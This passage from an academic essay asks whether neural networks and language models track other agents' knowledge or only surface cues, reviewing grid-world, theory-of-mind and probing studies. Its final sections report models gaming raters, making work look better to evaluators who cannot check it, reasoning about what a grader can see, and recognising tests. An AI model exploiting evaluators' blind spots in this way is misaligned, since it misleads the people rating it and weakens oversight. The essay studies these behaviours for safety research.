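A visibility variable could be false in the same way, if a learned map combined a direction that tracks "can observe" with an unrelated one that steers the model away from "unknown". This is less of a problem for Prakash and colleagues, who got the same effects in Llama-3-70B's binding and answer lookbacks by copying whole lists of activations, which requires no learned map. It would still be useful to remove the directions that carry the visibility ID and check whether the answers get worse.

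### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that the choice of map matters. They define a match between a network *L* and an algorithm *H* by the condition

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and that researchers should choose that class to suit the explanation's purpose, such as predicting how the network will handle new cases.

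The strictest versions, such as *constructive* abstraction, require a separate group of units for each variable of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also uses constructive abstraction. This requirement is often too strict for trained networks, because their variables tend to share units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. No grouping of its units matched the expected algorithm, but researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations.

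Geiger and colleagues also consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except for a mistake on one input. A more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in would match the network perfectly. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, because it may predict better and lets us say that the network misrepresented that input. The same reasoning favors "what Joe knows" over a list of cues extended to include all the network's errors.

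But even a perfect match under a well-chosen map would not determine what to call the variables, because their names are not part of the condition. Lurz's recipe can therefore still be applied. If a variable called "Bob believes that the cup contains coffee" and one called "the text says that Bob could observe the coffee being poured" have the same values in every story and the same effects on the answer, they match the network equally well.

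Geiger and colleagues first assume that a computation's inputs and outputs have meanings, then use those meanings to work out what a variable in the middle represents. If the inputs are about people and what they can see, the variable's causal role may be enough to make it about those people's beliefs. A skeptic who thinks that a language model's inputs are only words will reject that assumption.

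## Whether the internal variable holds up under new cues and new tasks

Researchers need new stories to test whether an internal variable represents what Joe knows or his lines of gaze. If it represents what he knows, it should respond when he doesn't know something for an unfamiliar reason, and it should guide the system's behavior in every task where his knowledge matters.

People who disagree about most of this subject can largely agree on the value of testing the variable with new cues and tasks, though not on how much a pass would prove. Those who hope to settle the question by looking inside the system want to find one variable with many causes and effects, and new cues and tasks are a good way to check that researchers have found one. Povinelli and Vonk themselves asked for a test with an arbitrary cue that the subject had never seen affect anyone. Buckner's conditions require an animal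 to start using new signs of what others see.

Halina's chain s → cs → b goes from an observable situation to the other agent's mental state, and from that state to what the agent does. New cues test the first step and new tasks test the second, and a system can succeed at one step but fail at the other.

### Food competition in a grid world

In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) recommended the chimpanzees' food competition as a task for artificial agents. Getting food gives an agent a clear goal, and researchers can add or change an artificial agent's components one at a time. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) built a simple version of the task in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A subordinate agent moves around a grid that also contains a dominant agent and one piece of food. The subordinate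 gains 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view, loses 1,000 for eating food inside it, and loses 0.1 for every step. It learned by trial and error over 20 million steps.

The best agent saw and moved relative to its own body instead of by fixed compass directions. It ate the food in 93.4% of the cases where it should have and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it should have. Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from each layer whether the dominant could see the food. The probes were reliable in three of the four types of agent, and their accuracy rose through the network before dipping slightly near the output.

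What the agent has to work out is simple enough to write down. The dominant's field of view covers 180 degrees and nothing blocks it. Let **o** be the direction in which the dominant faces, **d** its position and **f** the position of the food. The dominant then sees the food, roughly, whenever

**o** · (**f** − **d**) ≥ 0

which means that the food is not behind it. The formula multiplies a direction by positions, and a weighted sum of the raw inputs can't do that, so the network must have combined them itself. But the formula is also all there is to learn. Nothing in this world depends on what the dominant remembers or believes, so "the dominant sees the food" and "the food is in front of the dominant" never come apart. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could decide from the dominant's orientation and the food's position, and that the chimpanzee experiments involved obstacles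 too. They call the skill "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed thousands of rounds of practice on the same task. An obvious next experiment would add a wall and check whether the direction found by the probe responds to it.

In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues used a task in which a player competes with an opponent that can be wrong about where treats are hidden. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes and may later change places. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes to the box where it last saw the best treat it knows of, and it reaches any contested box first, so the player has to pick the best treat that the opponent will leave. In one difficult trial, the opponent misses the hiding of the large treat, watches the hiding of the small one, and then misses a swap between the two. It goes to the box where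 it saw the small treat, which now contains the large one. The player should therefore take the small treat, even though the opponent doesn't know the large one exists.

Michelson and colleagues generated 296 orders of events, which gave 47,040 different trials. They sorted these by whether there was an opponent and, if so, whether it had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. A small network with a memory, trained on the correct choices, scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial in its training set. Networks trained on fewer kinds of trial did much worse on the kinds left out. One set of networks was trained only on trials with a fully informed opponent and all the trials with no opponent, much like an animal's training before a food competition. These networks did poorly when the opponent was uninformed or misinformed.

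Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns". That is probably right, but the training set made such patterns easy to learn. The opponents in training were fully informed and always took the large treat, so the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent, and otherwise the large one" was correct on every trial and did not need information about the wall. The network that trained on everything is harder to interpret, because its accuracy is consistent with having learned either a variable for the opponent's beliefs or a long list of patterns. Michelson and colleagues suggest probing its activations.

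Training on more tests of theory of mind does not necessarily help language models either. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models improved on the tests they practiced by trial and error, but scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on a test they had not trained on, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

### A belief module that can still fail

In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (2025), Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda started from a solution they had written by hand to find out which part of the task is hard to learn. One chain of modules computes what the player sees at each moment, where it believes the treats are and which box it should choose. A parallel chain does the same for the opponent, and the player's decision takes the result into account. This system scored 100%.

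Next, a small neural network replaced one hand-written module at a time, trained only on whether the player's final choice was correct. When training left out the hardest test trials, which included every trial with a misinformed opponent, the learned module that detects whether something is blocking the opponent's view did worst. With that module learned and the others still written by hand, the system scored between 40% and 52% on the hardest trials, where guessing would give 20%. A learned module for the opponent's beliefs worked on these trials once training included some simple cases of an uninformed opponent.

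A system can fail new cases even when it has a module for the opponent's beliefs. The system that scored 40% to 52% still had its handwritten module, but it got about half of the new cases wrong because it misjudged what the opponent could see. An animal with the same fault would look like a behavior-reader. Researchers who can look inside the system can check whether the fault lies between the cue and the variable or between the variable and the answer.

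Training did not check what each learned module passed to the next, so a network meant to compute beliefs might compute something else that happens to produce good choices.

Michelson and colleagues also tried something similar to the bucket test, in which a chimpanzee uses her own experience of a bucket to judge what someone else can see. They made the player's and opponent's modules share weights. In one version, the shared modules learned only from the player's own experience, and the system then applied them to the opponent. This did not consistently improve performance on new trials. The player normally sees everything, so it has little experience of being uninformed, but randomly blocking its view during training did not consistently help either.

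### Recognizing an opponent's strategy

Ostrow, Yang and Seo found an internal state that does carry over to new cases, although it may have little to do with beliefs. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (2022), they trained a network to play matching pennies, where each player picks one of two pennies and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network had a layer of 128 units that carried information from round to round. The network's only input was its own last choice and whether it had won.

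The network trained against 310 opponents, all simple algorithms. Some repeated a fixed pattern, for example, and others looked for biases in the network's recent choices. The opponent changed every 150 rounds without warning. A linear classifier could identify the current training opponent from the network's activations with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. A conference abstract about the same research, Ostrow's *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (2022), gives a figure of 96%, even after the network had played other opponents in between.

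The researchers then changed the activations to those typical of a different opponent. Let **s** be the activations, let the rows of **W** be the directions that distinguish the opponents, and let **c** be the desired position along those directions. The new activations are

**s**′ = **s** + **W**<sup>T</sup>(**c** − **W** **s**)

Replacing only the part of the activations that identifies the opponent reduced the network's reward to about the level of random play. The replaced directions were at right angles to the one that directly sets the network's choice, so the change must have worked through later processing.

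The network also did well against 193 opponents from classes it had never faced. For 129 of them, its activations were close to those for a familiar opponent. For another 42, its activations were far from those for any familiar opponent and near the edge of its usual range.

So the state supports good play against old opponents and seems to help with new ones. But it represents a strategy, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. No opponent in this game misses an event or has a false belief about where something is. Povinelli and Vonk's clever behavior-reader would need this kind of state. The fall in reward also doesn't show whether the network mistook one opponent for another. If it did, it should have played the best reply to the wrong opponent, but the reward alone doesn't reveal which choices it made.

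### The same belief in different tasks

A mindreader should also be able to use one belief for many purposes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of one problem. In the first, Jason is in a room with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o has to predict which one he will open. Across all 243 combinations, its answers agreed best with a rule-based model of how people weigh beliefs, desires and effort. The problem is fairly easy. The box is the right answer 85% of the time, because Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes.

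In the second version, the character is at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and genres replace fruit. Every combination in the first version has a counterpart in the second, so a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to action should give similar answers to both. GPT-4o's answers correlated between the two versions at only 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.78 when it inferred beliefs from actions, and 0.18 when it inferred desires.

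Muchovej and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's consistency by checking whether it would predict an action from the beliefs or desires it had inferred from that action. It often did not. This is the stronger result because it doesn't require GPT-4o to reason about people as humans do. The comparison between the two versions is less clear-cut, since waiting for a film and crossing a room may not be equally unpleasant. Both experiments also give GPT-4o many of the relevant facts outright, so they reveal little about how it detects what someone believes.

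GPT-4o is also an old model. Muchovej and colleagues tested only a version from May 2024 and leave open whether their conclusion applies more widely. Results for newer models are mixed.

In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what a character would do when the story contained a fact the character couldn't know. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog finds an injured person deep in the bushes. The question is whether Mark will look for his dog or call for help. People answered 92% of such questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%, where guessing would give 50%.

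The stories don't state that Mark is unaware of the injured person, and the question doesn't mention knowledge, so a model has to infer that his knowledge matters. When the researchers instructed models to consider what characters know, accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best model reached 85%. The models could apparently infer much of what was needed but often didn't. But the right answer is always the action of someone who lacks the knowledge, so the instruction might just have biased models toward that option. A second task makes this less likely. Models had to identify characters who acted on knowledge they couldn't have, and half of the stories contained no such mistake. The same instruction raised scores on the whole set by 12.6 points.

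*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even wider gap in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so the model tended to favor the wrong one. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%. Giving it a solved example raised prediction accuracy to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on questions about judging a character's behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%. If one variable had guided both prediction and judgment, we would expect better use of that variable to help with both. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly describes the connections between models' representations of beliefs and their planning as brittle.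 *DialToM* (2026) reports a gap between inferring mental states in a conversation and forecasting what follows in all 14 models it covers, though the gap is unusually narrow in Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5 does better when it has to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give other agents particular true or false beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but changes of context affected it more than they affected the humans. The researchers also matched these tasks to ordinary questions about beliefs. For some models, failing the question predicted failing the task, but for GPT-5 it did not. If, as Sober argued, responses that share an internal state tend to occur together, this result is evidence against a shared state in GPT-5. The evidence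 is weak, because most of GPT-5's planning failures could have had other causes.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated games against computer opponents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters for the moves, GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and outperformed people. The researchers inferred how it reasoned by fitting mathematical models to its choices. The fits are more informative than a score, but they are still evidence from behavior. The network that played matching pennies also adapted to new opponents by tracking their strategies.

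### A bucket test for a language model

None of these studies of language models took an internal variable found with familiar cues and checked whether it responds to a new cue. The bucket test offers a way to do this. Penn and Povinelli proposed a version with visors. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues left that version out of the plan for Standoff in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (2022) because it depends on learning from very few examples. Language models are good at this kind of learning, since they can often use a new word after reading one definition.

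Suppose a prompt begins by defining two invented materials: velm, which blocks light, and drosk, which lets light pass freely. Joe then stands behind a pane of velm while the keeper moves the fruit from the first bag to the second. The definitions don't mention anyone seeing, knowing or doing anything, and the model's training data contains nothing about how people behave around velm. In half of the prompts the two words swap meanings, so the sound of a word can't reveal the answer.

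The researchers should first find the variable using only familiar cues, such as shut doors and blindfolds, and then apply the same probe, unchanged, to the new stories. Descriptions of a shut door and a pane of velm share few words, so a probe that had only learned words like "shut" would fail.

This alone would not rule out a variable for lines of gaze, because velm blocks those too. The test needs a case where Joe has a clear line of gaze but still ends up not knowing. Suppose a vapor called ossim returns a person's brain to its state an hour earlier. Joe watches the keeper move the fruit, then breathes ossim. In another story, Joe is behind velm during the move, but Mary tells him about it afterwards and he trusts her. If the variable was originally high when Joe missed the move, the hypotheses predict the following values.

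| What the variable tracks | Behind velm | Behind drosk | Clear view, then ossim | Behind velm, then told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cues only | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| No clear line of gaze | High | Low | Low | High |
| Not knowing about the move | High | Low | High | Low |

Besides reading the variable, researchers should copy its value from the drosk story into the velm story. If the model uses the variable for every task, this should change its answers to all four questions about Joe, from where he will walk to what will surprise him. If a model answers every question about velm correctly while the variable stays the same, it has reached its answers another way, perhaps by working through the definition from scratch. Nobody could tell these cases apart in a chimpanzee.

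A failure may just mean that the model misunderstood the definition of velm. To rule this out, researchers could first ask the model whether a lamp behind a pane of velm would light up the room, and use only the prompts where it answers correctly.

A skeptic could still object if the variable passed this test. The model has read many stories in which people miss things in the dark or forget them after a blow to the head, so it may connect "light" and "brain" with the right answers by association, as Heyes's imagined chimpanzee connects glancing with hiding. More remote definitions would make this less plausible. The skeptic could also say that the variable tracks anything that leaves no trace of the move in Joe's brain, but that description is close to a functionalist's definition of not knowing.

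The adapted test loses one feature of the original, since a model that receives only text has nothing like the chimpanzee's experience of looking out of a bucket. An agent in a grid world could take a test closer to the original. A new kind of tile would first block the agent's own view, and the opponent would later stand behind the same tile.

### Trying the method on networks of known design

Nobody knows how often a behavior-reader would pass this test, or how often a mindreader would fail it. Researchers could find out by building networks with workings fixed in advance. Some would have a separate rule for each cue, some would have one shared variable for lines of gaze, and some would have a variable for what the other agent knows, which changes when that agent sees, hears or forgets something. A second team would then apply the whole procedure without knowing which network was which.

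The results would show how strongly a pass supports mindreading. Suppose 18 of 20 known mindreaders pass and only 2 of 20 known behavior-readers do. A pass then multiplies the odds of mindreading by 9, so even odds become nine to one. If 12 of the behavior-readers pass, the factor is only 1.5. Most of the behavior-readers tested should therefore have the shared variable for lines of gaze. If most had separate rules instead, a method that can only recognize separate rules would look far better than it is.

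Standoff would suit this purpose. Its opponent is a program that stores where it last saw each treat, so researchers can read the opponent's actual state, *cs*, directly, which they can't do with Joe. The handwritten system of modules could serve as a known mindreader by Penn and Povinelli's definition. The agent from the simple food competition is close to a known behavior-reader, because its world contains only positions and directions to learn about.

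A method that works well on tidy, hand-built networks could work badly on large language models, which are messier. Researchers could test it on something closer to a large language model by training small language models on specially written stories. In one set of stories, characters would act only on what they had a clear line of gaze to, ignoring what others tell them and never forgetting anything. In the other set, they would act on what they know. Training on the second set doesn't guarantee that a model will form a variable for knowledge, as the Standoff network that learned from every kind of trial illustrates. To ensure that it has one, researchers could force all information about a character through a narrow layer trained to report what the character knows, but this would again make the network less like an ordinary language model.

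Some critics may deny that any of these networks is a mindreader, arguing that even a handwritten belief module only summarizes cues. Researchers could ask these critics to describe a network that would qualify, and add it to the set.

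## Models that may track what their evaluators know

Misjudging Joe, a character in a story, has little consequence for a model, but what its raters know affects how training changes it. Training rewards answers that people rate highly, but raters can only mark down the mistakes they notice. As *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out, training may therefore favor what raters believe is good over what is good. It cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models made their work seem better than it was to people who lacked the time or expertise to check it. *RLHS* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that feedback from users who cannot see everything an assistant does could teach it to deceive them.

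A model could adapt to what its raters miss by learning that certain kinds of mistakes don't lower its score, which is a rule about cues. Or it could represent that a particular rater cannot check a particular claim, which would be mindreading.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect some such adaptation. It considers an evaluator who scores answers against their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn during training, every agent that keeps scoring well will give the answer the evaluator believes, even when it is false. The paper calls such an agent an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, an honest agent and a simulator do equally well in training, so training may produce either. But the paper defines a simulator by its answers, so one could work by modeling the evaluator's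 beliefs or by following a long list of rules about which answers score well.

### One paper, several raters

Suppose a model summarizes a paper about a blood-pressure drug. The abstract gives the drug's average effect, but only the body of the paper mentions that a fifth of the patients left the trial early. Throughout training, the model's prompt describes a rater who has read only the abstract. This rater notices a wrong figure for the drug's effect, but not for the number of patients who left. The model ends up checking the figure for the effect more carefully than the figure for dropouts.

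On the behavior-reading hypothesis, the model follows a rule that mistakes about details missing from the abstract don't lower its score. On the mindreading hypothesis, it represents that the rater doesn't know how many patients left. Every rater in training had read only the abstract, so "missing from the abstract" and "unknown to the rater" apply to the same details. The ratings therefore reward the model equally for tracking either one.

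Now the researchers give the rater the full text and tell the model so. If the model follows the rule about the abstract, it should get the dropouts wrong as often as before. If it represents what the rater knows and adjusts its care accordingly, it should make fewer such mistakes. The researchers should compare the same detail across raters, because details in the body of a paper may be harder to find than those in the abstract.

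One new rater is not enough, since the model may also have learned to take more care when it sees the words "full text". It would help to add two more raters, one who has the full text but hasn't opened it and one who received only the abstract but ran the trial herself. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts about whether the model will check the dropouts carefully.

| The rater… | Rule about the abstract | Rule about "full text" | Represents what the rater knows |
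|---|---|---|---|
| has read only the abstract | No | No | No |
| has read the full text | No | Yes | Yes |
| has the full text but hasn't opened it | No | Yes | No |
| has only the abstract but ran the trial | No | No | Yes |

The hypotheses also make different predictions about activations. Researchers could train a probe on the familiar raters to separate details the rater can check from details she can't, then apply it unchanged to the new raters. If the model has only the rule about the abstract, the probe's output for the dropouts should be the same for every rater. If the probe has found a representation of what the rater knows, its output should follow the last column of the table.

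Researchers could also copy activations from the run with the rater who conducted the trial into a run with an ordinary rater who has read only the abstract. If the model represents the rater's knowledge and uses it widely, this one change should affect how carefully it checks the dropouts, how much background it gives about them, and whether it predicts that the rater would spot a wrong figure.

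Looking inside a model is especially useful if the model is conscientious. Such a model would check every figure no matter who was reading, so researchers couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it represents what the rater knows, but they could still find evidence of this in its activations.

### Beginners, professors and famous names

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The nearest studies look for broader information about a user, such as expertise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert, the claimed level changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points.

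To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations for the different kinds of user, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The average activations for beginners and advanced users had a similarity of 0.903, and those for intermediate and advanced users 0.997. Activations for prompts with an opinion but no introduction pointed almost the opposite way, with similarities of −0.955 or below. The researchers concluded that the models do not encode expertise.

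That conclusion is too strong. The values near −1 suggest that they measured each group's average **c** from the overall average. If the four groups are the same size, then

**c**<sub>none</sub> + **c**<sub>beginner</sub> + **c**<sub>intermediate</sub> + **c**<sub>advanced</sub> = 0

Anything the three groups with an introduction share will therefore push them in one direction and the remaining group in the other, so the three may look alike mainly because they all contain an introduction. Wang and colleagues also did not train a probe for expertise. Their result is better evidence that these models barely *use* claimed expertise when deciding whether to agree. It does not identify a variable that we could test to see whether a cue-based reading is right.

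Newer models respond to who the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Made-up people with the same employers had a smaller effect, so the employer was not the only cue. The drop was 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users. A mindreader might become less confident with someone who knows a lot about AI models, but a model might instead associate certain names with discussions of how AI models fail. Zhong and colleagues measured behavior and varied the user's identity rather than the user's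 knowledge, so they did not rule out the second explanation.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) comes closer to varying what an audience knows. In a game where players give clues to pictures, two copies of a model share a set of stories that their opponents haven't read, and each copy learns which other player knows them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a card with a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, a clue that only its partner could recognize. A mindreader would do this, but so could a model following a rule to allude to the shared stories, and the evidence is again behavioral.

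### A model's picture of its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked inside three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They collected about 58,000 conversations and prompts and asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, complexity of reasoning and tolerance for errors, but not about the user's knowledge of a particular subject. They then used one linear map to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained both maps to make the copy give the same answers about the user as the original.

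In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing these numbers toward a different value of an attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random push. The model therefore uses this state when answering questions about the user, although the push also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time. The direction from low to high tolerance for errors nearly coincided with the directions from skeptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational and from adversarial to benign. A researcher looking for a representation of the rater's tolerance for errors could therefore easily find one of the rater's friendliness instead.

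Holmov and colleagues also compared two sets of probes. They trained the first set on prompts that began with an explicit sign of the attribute. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The second set, trained on the models' activations in natural conversations, scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the prompts with explicit signs. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since those for natural conversations were the model's own answers about the user. Still, the first set seems to have learned mostly the explicit signs. A probe trained on the sentence "the rater has read only the abstract" could fail in the same way when a rater's ignorance shows only in her questions. The second set may also rely on cues, such as a conversation's topic and tone.

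Researchers can check for the simplest cues by training a classifier on the text alone. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) did this for models' tendency to agree with users. Probes on activations outperformed the text classifiers by 15.2 percentage points for one Llama model but did worse by 8.7 points for a Falcon model. Even when a probe does better, the result rules out only the cues that the text classifier could detect, and a classifier that counts words misses most of what a sentence means.

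The difficulty remains even when researchers intervene on the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which steering seemed to show that a model monitors its own beliefs. The measured quantities could be predicted from the names in the prompt, so the steering could have just disturbed a calculation based on those names.

### Awareness of a grader

Most of the evidence about evaluators comes from AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model sometimes showed awareness of a grader during training without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines this in more detail, using programming tasks and a version of the model somewhat different from the released one.

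The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic describes in its Transformer Circuits Thread. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions resemble the thought log that Chalmers proposed, although Anthropic warns that they can be wrong.

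The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a Claude model judge the descriptions of their activations. They called awareness "nominal" if the model being studied only noted that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions. Both kinds increased during training and were more common in tasks that Anthropic had classed as high risk for grader exploitation. They were rare in transcripts of the model's use inside the company.

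As a check, the researchers compared activations for phrases such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without an added statement that someone would grade the work. The resulting directions broadly agreed with the descriptions. Steering the model away from grader awareness lowered its reward and made it less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. But when the researchers made the training prompts look more like ordinary use, these habits declined while measured awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also encourage them.

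These experiments show that an internal state related to grading affects the model's behavior. They do not rule out a cue-based explanation, because Anthropic never varied what the grader knew. A state that represented "presentation counts here" could have produced all of these results. The exploitative descriptions sound more like mindreading, since they concern how someone will interpret the work. But a language model wrote them, and its training rewarded only descriptions that helped rebuild the activation. "The grader will like this" and "this scores well" might help equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the task the same and vary which parts of the work the grader receives, as in the summary example.

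Models sometimes write about what an evaluator can see. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied the written reasoning of a version of its o3 model that had not yet had safety training. In one test, the model inferred from its instructions that a review board "can't check" its answers, then considered whether a hidden evaluation might. This reasoning is closer to "this rater cannot check this" than anything in the activation studies. But it is evidence from text, and OpenAI did not compare reviewers who could check the answers with reviewers who couldn't. A model could have learned to write this whenever its instructions mention private answers.

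### Recognizing a test

A model can recognize a test without representing anyone's knowledge, just as a student can recognize an exam by its layout. During part of o3's training, explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, recognition of alignment testing stayed at zero, but reasoning about scoring and oversight increased on both kinds of test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished tests from ordinary use in six models, ranking a random test above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes mostly track a surface cue, the standard layout of test questions, and fail on free-form prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that directions built from different wordings of the same idea often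 don't match.

### Persuading people and a rational bot

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model understands a rater's mind just because it gets the rater to believe that a poor summary is good. The researchers had people and o3 try to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as AI safety and the speed of AI development, which made nine facts in all. The persuader knew all nine, but the target was missing four. Revealing two of the facts would win the target over, while revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal, so the persuader needed to know what the target knew and wanted. In some games the researchers displayed this information, and in others the persuader had to ask for it.

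The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully and chose the proposal that best suited its assigned preferences. Later targets were people, first with assigned preferences and then with their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | Information | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Displayed | 65% | 22% |
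| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Displayed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Displayed | 94% | 54% |

When information was hidden, o3 did no better against the bot than someone revealing facts at random, but it persuaded about half of the people with assigned preferences. It asked those people about their knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game, and the same messages would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games. So o3 must have relied on something other than planned changes to the target's beliefs. It revealed many facts, and people may have volunteered what they wanted or accepted a proposal that suited both sides. When information was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant for either group of people.

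Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has an "associative" theory of mind, which links signs of mental states to behavior, while people also have a "causal" one, which treats mental states as causes that a persuader can change. They acknowledge that o3 might instead have failed against the bot because of limits in planning or memory. o3 succeeded 65% of the time when the information was displayed, which shows that it can use facts about what a target knows when given them. o3 dates from 2025, and the newer GPT-5 outperformed people in the study that required planning what others would believe, without conversation. The experiments still show that influence over a person is weak evidence of mindreading, because a persuader can succeed without working out what that person knows.

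### Whether the difference matters for safety

On one view, it hardly matters which hypothesis is true. A rater who gives a flawed summary a high score is equally misled whether the model represented what she didn't know or followed a rule about abstracts. The proposed remedies don't depend on the answer either. *RLHS* has evaluators judge an assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* explores modeling what evaluators believe to interpret their feedback. Rules based on cues may be harder to monitor, since researchers would have to find many separate rules instead of one variable.

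The opposing view is that the difference determines how a model behaves with new raters and new tasks. A model can't use a rule about abstracts when it writes software, but it could still use a representation of what an evaluator can check. OpenAI raises the related concern that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it, it will behave well only when it believes that.

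The difference could also affect how well a simple remedy works. Suppose one rater in ten has the full text and takes off a point for a wrong dropout figure, and the model can tell which raters these are. If the model follows only the rule about abstracts, each such mistake costs it an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points

whoever the rater is, so training should push it to take more care with everyone. If it represents what each rater knows, the mistake costs a full point with an informed rater and nothing with the other nine. Training may then make it careful only with informed raters, and the summaries for everyone else may not improve. A model that relied on the words "full text" would do the same, at least until it met the rater who ran the trial.

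The second view is more convincing for models that work with many kinds of people on many tasks, because a narrow rule will often fail there. But a broad enough set of cue rules could carry over almost as well, so the practical risk depends on how widely the model's adaptation extends as well as on what its internal state represents. Representing a reader's knowledge could also make a model more helpful, since it could point out the figures she can't check.
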